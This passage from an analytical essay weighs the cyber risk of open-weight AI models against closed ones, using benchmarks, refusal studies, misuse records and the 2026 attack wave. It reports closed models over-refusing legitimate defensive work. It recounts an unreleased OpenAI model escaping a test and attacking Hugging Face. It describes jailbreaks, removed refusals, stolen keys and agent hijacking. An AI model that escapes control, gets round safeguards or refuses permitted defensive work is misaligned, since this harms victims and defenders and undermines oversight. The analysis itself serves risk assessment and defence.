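GLM-5.3 remained well behind closed models on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Even if it had completed those three on every attempt, its average success rate would have been only 23%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average rates of 27% for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on its multi-stage suite.

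The gap had narrowed in ordinary programming. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, and that GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. CAISI's PortBench scores from July therefore probably no longer show how well open-weight models rewrite programs.

### GPT-6 Astra and the newest models

Closed models moved ahead again within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have done better on the older flaws because its training data included descriptions of them, or the newer flaws may be harder.

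Once closed models get full marks on the original test, open-weight models can only narrow the gap in scores, even if the real difference in skill is growing. GLM-5.3's 54.4% on the original test can't be compared with 39% on the rebuilt one.

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of a much harder cyber range. Zero Energy took five months to build, follows many recommended defences and contains no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, down from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Because a closed model can now complete a whole attack for less than many companies pay for a day of a consultant's time,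 price alone is a weak reason for a capable attacker to prefer open weights, and freedom from supervision is a better one.

The test had limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three closed models and no open-weight ones, so nobody has measured the lag on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, and an open-weight model that trailed it by four to seven months would reach its level between January and April 2027. This projection assumes that open-weight developers can match an unusually large jump as quickly as they matched smaller ones. AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict this, though GLM-5.3's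 exploit scores a month later suggest that developers sometimes can.

There is even less evidence about the newest open-weight models. In Moonshot's own test, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored far ahead of Kimi K3, but neither K3.1 Pro nor V4.1-Flash seems to have had an independent cyber test yet.

### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar models that no company supervises. Defenders have longer than the lag if they get a closed model before the public does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A developer of open weights can also give defenders more time, as Z.ai did with its two-week delay.

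Whether the time is enough depends on how long repairs take to reach users:

time exposed = time to find, repair and install − (lag + early access)

If open models trail closed ones by four months and defenders get one month of early access, defenders have five months before open models catch up. A browser maker that finds a flaw in one month, repairs it in two weeks and updates its users in another two weeks has three months to spare. If the supplier of a hospital scanner also finds its flaw in a month, but needs three months to approve the repair and the hospital takes four more to install it, the scanner is exposed for three months. Installing the repair three months sooner would protect the scanner just as well as lengthening the lag by three months.

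For some attacks, the lag between closed and open models gives defenders no advance warning. GLM-5.3 did not need to match the best closed models to attack Firefox, because published patches showed where the flaws were. Getting patches to users sooner after publishing them would help against such attacks. Attackers who can get past a closed provider's checks also don't have to wait for open weights.

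A single high score would be weak evidence that the lag is closing, because the developer may have trained for that test. Better evidence would be several open-weight models in a row matching closed models less than four months old. The tests should be unpublished and not yet mastered by closed models, with equal effort spent on tuning both kinds of model. Testers should also record how often each model completes a whole attack and what each completion costs. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 would have to finish six or seven runs in ten to match July's closed models. By December, the best closed models were finishing every run on a harder network.

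## What safeguards stop on closed and on open models

When open-weight models catch up with closed ones, attackers get the same skill without a host's protections. The number of attackers who gain that skill depends on how many the host was stopping and how many of those already had an equally good model that nobody supervises. Suppose 100 people want to use a closed model for attacks, and the host stops 60 of them. If 40 of those 60 can already get such a model elsewhere, publishing the weights gives the skill to 20 more people. If none of them can, all 60 gain it. If the host was stopping only five people, at most five gain it.

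Nobody knows the real numbers. Refusal tests and companies' records of misuse give some idea of how many attackers a host stops.

### What survives publication

A company that hosts a model has several chances to stop an attacker. Google uses automatic filters, safeguards inside its Gemini models and account closures. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models block some requests outright, such as those for developing ransomware. Riskier dual-use requests go through a verification programme so that professional cyber defenders can keep working.

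| Safeguard | On a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers | The host can ask for proof of identity or employment | Hosting companies can check their own customers, but nobody checks downloaders |
| Automatic filters | The host can block requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to filter |
| Monitoring | The host can investigate suspicious use and warn victims | Nobody else sees private use |
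| Bans | A banned customer needs another way in | A banned customer can run a copy |
| Trained refusals | They apply to every customer | They stay in each copy until a user removes them |

Only the trained refusals travel with the weights, and the developer can no longer update or withdraw the copies.

### How often open-weight models refuse

In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals with 30 requests for help with attacks, each stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them. Publicly known prompts for getting round refusals mostly made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave the model 10 ExploitBench tasks, which involve writing an exploit for a known browser flaw, and it refused none of them.

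The results differ because the exploit tasks did not state a criminal purpose. A browser maker's security staff might set the same task to find out how urgent a repair is. CAISI had stated a criminal purpose in the first set because so much security work is dual-use. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to respond more to users' stated intentions than to what they ask it to produce. This stops careless attackers and people who ask on impulse, but an attacker has no reason to mention a crime.

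CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without extra filters, as a private user would, and tested the American closed models with the filters that ordinary customers face. The comparison shows which safeguards an attacker would face in each case, but not which developer trained its model better. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. People who have the weights can remove those refusals, so the agency says the model is at least as easy to misuse as its results show.

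Other open-weight models did no better on realistic tasks. In tests that NIST reported, Kimi K3 attempted exploits and a simulated attack. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused short tasks, mostly those that involved reverse engineering.

Refusals of openly malicious requests were much weaker a year earlier. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of such requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The four American models evaluated included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the difference may have come more from how developers trained their models than from whether they published the weights.

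### Refusing attackers and defenders alike

A host can reduce misuse by refusing more requests, but defenders then lose help too. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, measured both effects on ten models in November. They took 430 known flaws and made three separate requests about each:

- Analysis: find and explain the flaw.
- Demonstration: show that the flaw is real, for instance by making the program crash.
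- Exploit: use the flaw to achieve something an attacker would want, such as reading private data.

The team counted every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. Demonstrations can be safe or risky, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how much of an attacker's work it would complete. A 1 only triggers the flaw, while a 4 is nearly a finished attack. The team counted demonstrations rated 1 or 2 as safe, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

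To check the ratings, the team gave two open-weight models finished demonstrations and asked them for exploits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 flaws with demonstrations rated 4, and on 15 without them. Demonstrations rated 3 raised its successes from 14 of 24 to 17, and lower-rated ones helped much less. So a host that could tell high-rated demonstrations from low-rated ones could help maintainers at little risk.

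None of the closed models distinguished safe requests from risky ones well. Five of the seven refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. These five refused all the demonstrations, including the 157 that the experts considered safe. Opus 4.8 refused a larger share of the safe demonstrations (93%) than of the risky ones (76%).

Saebo and colleagues score each model by its "refusal quality":

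refusal quality = share of safe requests helped + share of risky requests refused − 1

A perfect model scores 1. A model that helps with everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses everything.

| | Safe requests helped | Risky requests refused | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: help with analysis, refuse the rest | 73.3% | 100% | 0.733 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.4% | 100% | 0.724 |
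| Opus 5.5 | 37.6% | 100% | 0.376 |
| GLM 5.3 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the ten models but slightly below the simple rule, which anyone could apply without judging any demonstrations. Its service helped with nearly all the analysis and refused everything else.

GPT-6 Astra would explain the flaw to the volunteer who maintains a free image program, but would not provide proof that it is real. The three open-weight models, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, would almost always try to provide the proof. Each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests. On the tasks that the team could check automatically, these three models completed 62% to 68% of the safe ones and 59% to 64% of the risky ones.

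Opus 5.5 was probably more skilful than the open-weight models, since it succeeded on 78% of the safe tasks it agreed to do. But it agreed to so few that it was less useful overall.

Saebo and colleagues report that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, leading closed models refused to help the company with critical defensive work. Its staff switched to open-weight models on their own machines. Attacking a company's servers and investigating that attack involve much of the same code, so a filter that checks only the text can easily block both.

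Three of the five models tested responded almost the same way when the user explained the purpose of a request, for example by saying they worked on a security team or were testing a client's system. Opus 5.5 became less willing to help with safe requests, and another closed model refused fewer risky ones. Anyone can make such a claim, so a host needs evidence from outside the conversation. Anthropic's verification programme can provide it, but a company that hasn't joined before an attack may not have time to apply during one.

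People also find demonstrations hard to judge. When Saebo and colleagues compared their three experts' ratings in pairs, the two experts disagreed in nearly 18% of cases about which side of the line a demonstration belonged on, so no filter could satisfy all three.

### Filters do most of the refusing

Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals by closed models. In 5,586 of them (99.5%), the host either blocked the request with a filter or switched to another model. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6 Astra, someone running the model privately would not have those filters.

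The figure doesn't prove that the closed models would have helped without their filters. When a filter blocks a request first, the model has no chance to refuse it, and 863 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate. To show how much protection the model itself provides, a developer would have to repeat the test with its filters off and publish the result.

Filters have also become quicker. GPT-5.6 Sol processed about 26,500 tokens on average before a refusal, while the newer GPT-6.1 Sol processed only 262. The delay matters because a model may finish the task before its host stops it. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra produced a working demonstration or exploit even though the session ended in a refusal.

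Hosts of open-weight models can filter too. All ten of MiMo V2.6 Pro's refusals came from the company hosting it for the test.

### Misuse of closed models

Attackers have still had a lot of help from closed models. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The users of 560 accounts (67%) had tried to use Claude to develop harmful programs, and nearly two thirds had sought help disguising files or code. Only 54 had used it to move through a network they had already entered.

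Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share of accounts Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period it covers to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The least skilled users attempted about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. This small difference suggests that Claude gave amateurs access to a range of methods that once required experience.

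Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used Claude to rebuild its tools whenever security products recognised them. Attackers therefore don't need open weights to keep producing new versions of their tools, but those who use a closed model have to avoid being noticed by its host, and Anthropic eventually noticed this group.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports similar misuse. The company banned accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, that had been trying to develop and refine malware. Between February 2024 and October 2025 it disrupted more than 40 networks involved in scams, propaganda or cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI thought at the time that attackers were using its models to work faster, without gaining new abilities. By May 2026, Google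 Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to use on an "industrial scale".

Bans are also less effective against people who use other customers' accounts. Criminals steal API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use a model, and use them or sell them to resellers. Anthropic reports that one hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The host had checked the real customer, who had done nothing wrong, but the attacker's requests were mixed in with that customer's own, and the customer paid for the computing.

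Some criminal services that claim to have their own models depend on closed ones. In February 2026 Google found that one of them, Xanthorox, advertised an independent model but relied on commercial models whose safeguards it had bypassed. Another group, which Anthropic investigated, claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

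Closed access seems to have protected the strongest models better. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cases it found involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which have weaker safeguards. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed each time. If the model's weights had been public, the group could have downloaded them.

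This evidence comes from a company that sells closed models. Anthropic also first offered Mythos only to selected defenders, so the effect of the safeguards can't be separated from the effect of limited access. But if the pattern is real, publishing the weights of a top model removes more protection than publishing those of a middling one, because middling models were already helping attackers even when hosts were monitoring them.

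### Why known cases are a biased sample

Most of the known cases involve closed models, but this doesn't show that attackers prefer them. Investigators learn about misuse of a closed model mainly because its host keeps records. The number of known cases is

known cases = actual cases × chance of discovery

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 attackers use closed models and another 1,000 run open-weight models privately. If hosts discover 30% of the first group and investigators discover 2% of the second, the public hears of 300 cases involving closed models and 20 involving open ones. Closed models would appear to cause fifteen times as much misuse, although the groups are the same size. Nobody has measured the actual discovery rate for either group.

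The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic's 832 accounts cover only misuse of its own models, because it cannot see misuse of others, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid being watched. The accounts are also not a random sample of the misuse Anthropic found, because Guru and colleagues selected those with enough detail to analyse. Anthropic likewise chose the cases in its September report because they were notable.

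The records also can't show what share of attackers a host stops. A ban ends the misuse on an account only after it has begun, and the attacker may then open another account or change models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says attackers may use different models for different parts of an operation. Such an attacker could give the most suspicious work to a private copy of an open model and everything else to a stronger closed model, whose host would see only harmless requests.

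Agencies that help victims of attacks have evidence that doesn't depend on one host's records. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC treats open weights and stolen access to closed models as alternatives. It doesn't say how many attackers use each, though that number would help most in this debate.

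Stolen access is still an unreliable substitute because a host can cancel the key, and the attacker then has to find another. In one of Anthropic's cases, a key lasted about three weeks.

### Protections meant to last

Developers would lose less by publishing weights if they could build protections that users can't remove. Some protections last because users want them. For example, criminals can hide instructions in an email or document to make a victim's AI system work for them, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2, though attacks designed specifically for the model were more successful. A company that runs GLM-5.2 has good reason to keep its resistance to hijacking.

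Refusals are different, because the person they are meant to stop controls the copy of the model. Researchers have tried to train models so that refusals survive further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues examined several such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and concluded that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are. That fits the view of Casper and colleagues that enough further training undoes any safeguard.

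Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without text about dangerous biology. The models showed no noticeable loss of other abilities. They resisted relearning the subject through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

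That weakness would matter more in software security, because an attacker can often give the model the missing information from public descriptions of flaws and their repairs. Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training had only a modest effect. That model has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the biology experiment, so the biology result may not hold for a model that size.

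AISI says no current approach guarantees safety, but several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. For example, leaving some material out of the training data and making refusals harder to remove would each make misuse take more effort, and an amateur might give up.

Once one skilled person has removed a model's protections and posted the altered copy, anyone can download it, including amateurs, as happened with gpt-oss. A protection therefore lasts only if removing it takes more effort than anyone willing to share the result would put in.

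## What recorded attacks and defences show

Attackers used AI far more in the autumn of 2026 than they had before, and many of them used open-weight models. Investigators seldom know which model an attacker used, and attackers could often get similar help elsewhere, so it is harder to establish how many attacks open-weight models made possible. Defenders used these models too, most visibly after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

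### The rise in autumn 2026

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's NCSC on November 24, describes a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Martin reports that organisations in several sectors had experienced such attacks. The NCSC found that AI made attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to operate, but that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses. An attacker can now find a forgotten access key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

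The FBI issued a similar warning on December 5. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reports that attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the bureau to use that term for AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI did not say who was responsible.

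Japan offers more detailed figures, and they cover break-ins whether or not the attacker used AI. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give the commission's counts of unauthorised access, from which the daily rates follow:

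| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1 to 16, 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The rate in early October was five times September's and fifteen times the previous year's average.

Britain's NCSC counted attacks that use AI, and those could multiply if criminals switched from older tools without attacking more often. The Japanese commission counts every reported break-in, so switching can't explain the rise in its figures. But those figures don't show what caused the rise, and *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Together, the British and Japanese evidence makes it likely that AI increased the number of successful attacks, though neither shows by how much.

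The Japanese figures also reflect when companies found a breach, which may be long after it began. Some October reports may concern older intrusions that companies found because they checked their systems after seeing the news.

### Reports, attacks and damage

One attack can produce many reports. On November 13, an attack on KARTE, an online service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to data breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed its own report, this attack would produce more reports than the commission received between April and mid-October.

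The same article cites a private survey in which MM Research Institute counted 237 breaches in Japan in November. Fifty-two were at companies that provide cloud services to other businesses, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. The commission received 830 reports in half of October, so the institute evidently counts differently, but both found a steep rise. The institute's figures suggest that attackers turned to companies whose systems hold many other firms' data.

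Breaches in Japan leaked the data of about 260 million people between April and mid-October, counting people once for each breach that affected them. Six of the 2,094 incidents exposed more than 10 million people each, so 0.3% of incidents accounted for at least 23% of the total. Four of the six were reported in October, after only two in the previous six months. Breaches of that size seem to have become more frequent too, although six cases are too few to establish a trend.

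The number of people affected is a rough measure of harm. A leaked list of customers' addresses may affect far more people than an attack that shuts down a hospital, but it does less damage.

Serious attacks had also been increasing before the autumn. Britain recorded 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the year before, according to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*. Eighteen seriously affected government, essential services or similar targets. No open-weight model was then known to be able to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, so other causes can evidently double the number of serious incidents in a year.

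### Versions of harmful programs

In the late 2010s, before language models could write useful code, AV-TEST, a German institute that tests security software, was recording more than 100 million new harmful programs a year. Many were slightly altered copies of programs that security companies already knew, so doubling the total would not necessarily add victims.

An attacker can also cause a major breach without any harmful program. The FBI warns that some attackers now misuse legitimate accounts and access keys instead, because these blend into a company's normal business. Security software that looks for harmful files can't detect this kind of attack, so it makes no difference how many versions of a program attackers have.

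The attacks of autumn 2026 give little support to the fear that open-weight models would overwhelm defenders with variants. The agencies mostly warned about attackers searching for weak points faster and in more places at once. Variants may also have increased, but nobody has shown that they account for much of the additional harm.

### Flaws found and flaws exploited

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% in 2026, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). AI helped people find many more flaws, but attackers did not exploit a larger share of them.

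But the total number of recorded flaws had more than doubled, passing 100,000 by mid-November. With the share constant at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400. The share for 2026 could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the most recently recorded flaws.

The number of exploited flaws is a poor guide to the number of victims, because attackers may use a flaw against one company or ten thousand. Many attacks, such as those that use a forgotten key, don't involve a recorded flaw.

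Martin (2026) reported on November 3, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that software companies were finding far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. These statements can both be true if attackers were mainly using AI to look for old mistakes, such as unprotected systems, and were not yet exploiting many newly discovered flaws.

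### Which models attackers used

Much of the autumn's activity involved Artex, a free program that connects a language model to security tools and lets the model carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Such programs help companies test their own defences, but attackers can use them against other people's systems. Artex users choose which model to connect, and the program works with closed models such as Claude and GPT as well as open-weight ones.

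The FBI found that most of the attacker-controlled copies of Artex it examined used Chinese models, chiefly DeepSeek's Flash family. The bureau attributed this to the models' good abilities, low prices and few visible safeguards (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). This is probably the best public evidence that open-weight models contributed to the rise.

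This evidence is limited because investigators can examine only the copies of Artex they find, and careful attackers hide theirs. Censys, a company that maps the internet, found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed online, but many more may sit on private networks, and the models on those systems could be quite different.

The finding also doesn't show that attackers needed public weights. A person can use a DeepSeek model in several ways, and only some of them depend on publication:

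| How the attacker uses the model | Who can stop the attacker | Possible if DeepSeek had kept the weights private? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek | Yes |
| Another company's hosting service | That company | No |
| A private copy | Nobody | No, unless the weights leaked |

The right policy depends on whether most of these attackers used DeepSeek's own service or ran private copies. If most used the service, better supervision by DeepSeek might have helped a lot, and keeping the weights private would have made little difference. If most ran private copies, no company could have supervised them. Low prices are at least as consistent with hosted use as with private use.

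Attackers could also use stolen and resold access to hosted models instead of open weights. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using Artex to steal API keys, then using those keys to get the computing they needed to steal more. An operation like that can keep running without open weights as long as it steals new keys faster than hosts cancel the old ones.

The timing of the rise doesn't separate these causes. Artex's developer released the program in August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of that month, and OpenAI released its closed GPT-6 Astra in September. The rise began in September, so all three could have contributed. Artex's developer later removed the program from the site where it first appeared, but the FBI says altered and archived copies remain in use, so free attack software can be as hard to recall as model weights.

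Britain's NCSC says that Artex and similar tools gave typical attackers no ability they could not already obtain, while the FBI says Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. The agencies may be describing different people, since a tool that mostly saves an experienced criminal time can give a beginner a new ability. The FBI's account is more worrying for open release, because a closed provider's checks are most likely to stop beginners.

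### Why the attacker's model is hard to identify

Commands from a language model look much like any other commands when they reach a victim's computer. Signs such as great speed may suggest that an AI system is involved, but they seldom show which model it is or who is running it.

A victim may be unable to identify the model that attacked it, even with detailed records. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on July 16, it had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker but still did not know which model was responsible, or even whether it was a hosted model or an open one. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the attacker was its own unreleased model, which had escaped during a test with its safeguards off (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

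Hugging Face knows more about language models than almost any other victim would, yet it learned which model was involved only after the developer, OpenAI, came forward. A criminal gang would have no reason to disclose the model it used. If OpenAI had stayed silent, people might reasonably but wrongly have suspected an open-weight model, because closed models normally have safeguards against such attacks.

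People can also blame AI for events that had nothing to do with it. In mid-November, failures disrupted Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks within days of the FBI's first alert about Artex. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had linked none of these outages to Artex and that several had technical causes.

Even if investigators prove that an attacker used DeepSeek Flash, they have not established the model's marginal risk, which depends on what the attacker would have done without it. To estimate that, they would also need to know whether the attacker had tried other models, and whether those had refused, cost too much or failed.

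### How Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Accounts differ on the role of GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), in the Hugging Face incident. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits the model with containing the attack. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026), Hugging Face's security team had already contained the intrusion when it used GLM-5.2 to review what had happened.

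Hugging Face's own account supports the more modest version. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) says that staff investigated with GLM-5.2. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026) gives more of the company's original disclosure. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, first noticed the intrusion. Staff then sent the records to leading closed models through commercial services to reconstruct what the attacker had done.

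The records contained real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff switched to running GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The attacker's data and the passwords and keys in the records stayed on the company's systems. Hugging Face found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

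Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. Its business depends on people sharing open models, so it has a commercial interest in giving this advice. But the advice follows from what happened, and the refusals Hugging Face describes are consistent with the tests by Saebo and colleagues, in which closed models' filters blocked many safe requests.

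The case shows that an open-weight model can be very useful after an attack, but not that one can stop an attack in progress. The victim also had powerful computers and experts in running language models, which few hospitals or town councils have.

### What defenders gain

Privacy is the benefit of open-weight models that closed providers find hardest to match. Records of a break-in often contain passwords, customers' details and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses. A bank or ministry may be unwilling, or legally unable, to send these records to another company, even one that promises confidentiality. With an open-weight model, its staff can analyse the records on a computer with no internet connection.

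Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. In AISI's comparisons, described earlier, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5 on short security tasks. At that price, a volunteer who maintains free software could afford to check every new version. But the low price comes from sharing a hosted server, so a small organisation using the largest models may have to choose between that price and the privacy of a server it doesn't share.

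Published weights are permanent, which also helps security teams that use a model in their routine work. They can test their copy once and know it will respond the same way when they need it urgently.

Closed providers could reduce some of these advantages. Willison sees the Hugging Face incident as strong evidence that unequal access to models harms defenders, but providers can widen access without releasing weights. Verification programmes like Anthropic's could spare more security teams from refusals in an emergency, though they would not help organisations that can't send their data to an outside provider.

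The year before the 2026 attacks, the NCSC forecast that releasing capable open models would probably make it easier to build specialised AI tools for both cyber defence and attack.

Benefits, like harms, should be compared with a baseline. If Hugging Face could have done the analysis with another open-weight model, GLM-5.2 itself added little. Without any open-weight models, its staff would apparently have needed days instead of hours, or would have had to persuade a closed provider to make an exception. To be consistent, anyone who counts every attack that used an open-weight model as harm from open weights should also count every such investigation as a benefit, and both totals would be too high.

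### The pace of repair

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws.

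The true proportion may be higher. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws before anyone updated the ledger, received other reports only recently, and reasonably put minor problems aside. Even so, the difference is so large that fixing flaws is clearly the slower part of the work.

Well-staffed projects can fix flaws quickly. Martin reported in November that the maintainers of Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds at a time. But each fix then has to reach everyone who uses the software. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to install across all their systems.

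Suppose researchers report r flaws a month to a project and its maintainers repair f of them. After t months, the number waiting is

backlog = starting backlog + (r − f) × t

If a project with no backlog receives 30 reports of flaws a month and repairs 10, it has 240 unrepaired flaws after a year. If AI doubles both numbers, to 60 reports and 20 repairs, the backlog after a year is 480. So when reports already outnumber repairs, AI that doubles both makes the backlog grow twice as fast.

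A longer list of reported flaws does not in itself add danger, because the flaws were there before anyone reported them. Maintainers are better off knowing about them, provided that attackers don't. But open-weight models can find the same flaws once they catch up with closed models, so the capability lag between the two limits how long maintainers have to work through the list.

The claim that defence gains as much as attack is weakest when it comes to fixing flaws. AI may help both sides equally to find them, but an attacker can exploit a flaw immediately, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get it to users.

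The NCSC's view is close to this. According to Martin, David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, has said that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can still do a lot with AI but can't use it in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that a failed attack usually costs a few cents of computing, while a defensive system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network could endanger patients.

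Repair is also too slow to stop an attack that is already under way. The FBI says some attackers using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It therefore advises organisations to let their systems isolate affected machines and cancel stolen passwords automatically, and to have staff review those actions afterwards. This automatic response is easier because current AI attacks are what the NCSC calls noisy, meaning they generate many attempts that security software can notice. The agency warns that future tools may be quieter.

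Most of the attacks that the NCSC saw exploited weaknesses that were not difficult to fix. An organisation can remove a forgotten key or protect an exposed system in an afternoon once it knows about the problem, and even a modest open-weight model may be able to help find it. Defenders could gain as much as attackers from help with weaknesses of this sort, provided they look for them first.

### Separating open weights from AI in general

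Comparing attacks before and after a major open-weight release would not isolate its effect, because releases can overlap, as they did in August and September 2026. A better test uses the lag between closed and open-weight models, since closed models usually gain an ability some months earlier. If attacks that need that ability rise soon after the closed release, this would suggest that AI in general is responsible. A rise that begins only after the open release would suggest that public weights matter.

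Suppose that public closed models gain an ability in January and open-weight models gain it in June. The figures are invented:

| Attacks per month | Before January | January to May | From June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that need the ability | 100 | 130 | 200 |
| All other attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Other attacks stayed level after January, so closed models may account for the first 30 additional attacks. After June, other attacks rose by 10%. Without open weights, attacks that need the ability might have risen by the same proportion, from 130 to 143. The estimated effect of open weights is

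200 − 130 × (1,100 ÷ 1,000) = 57 attacks a month

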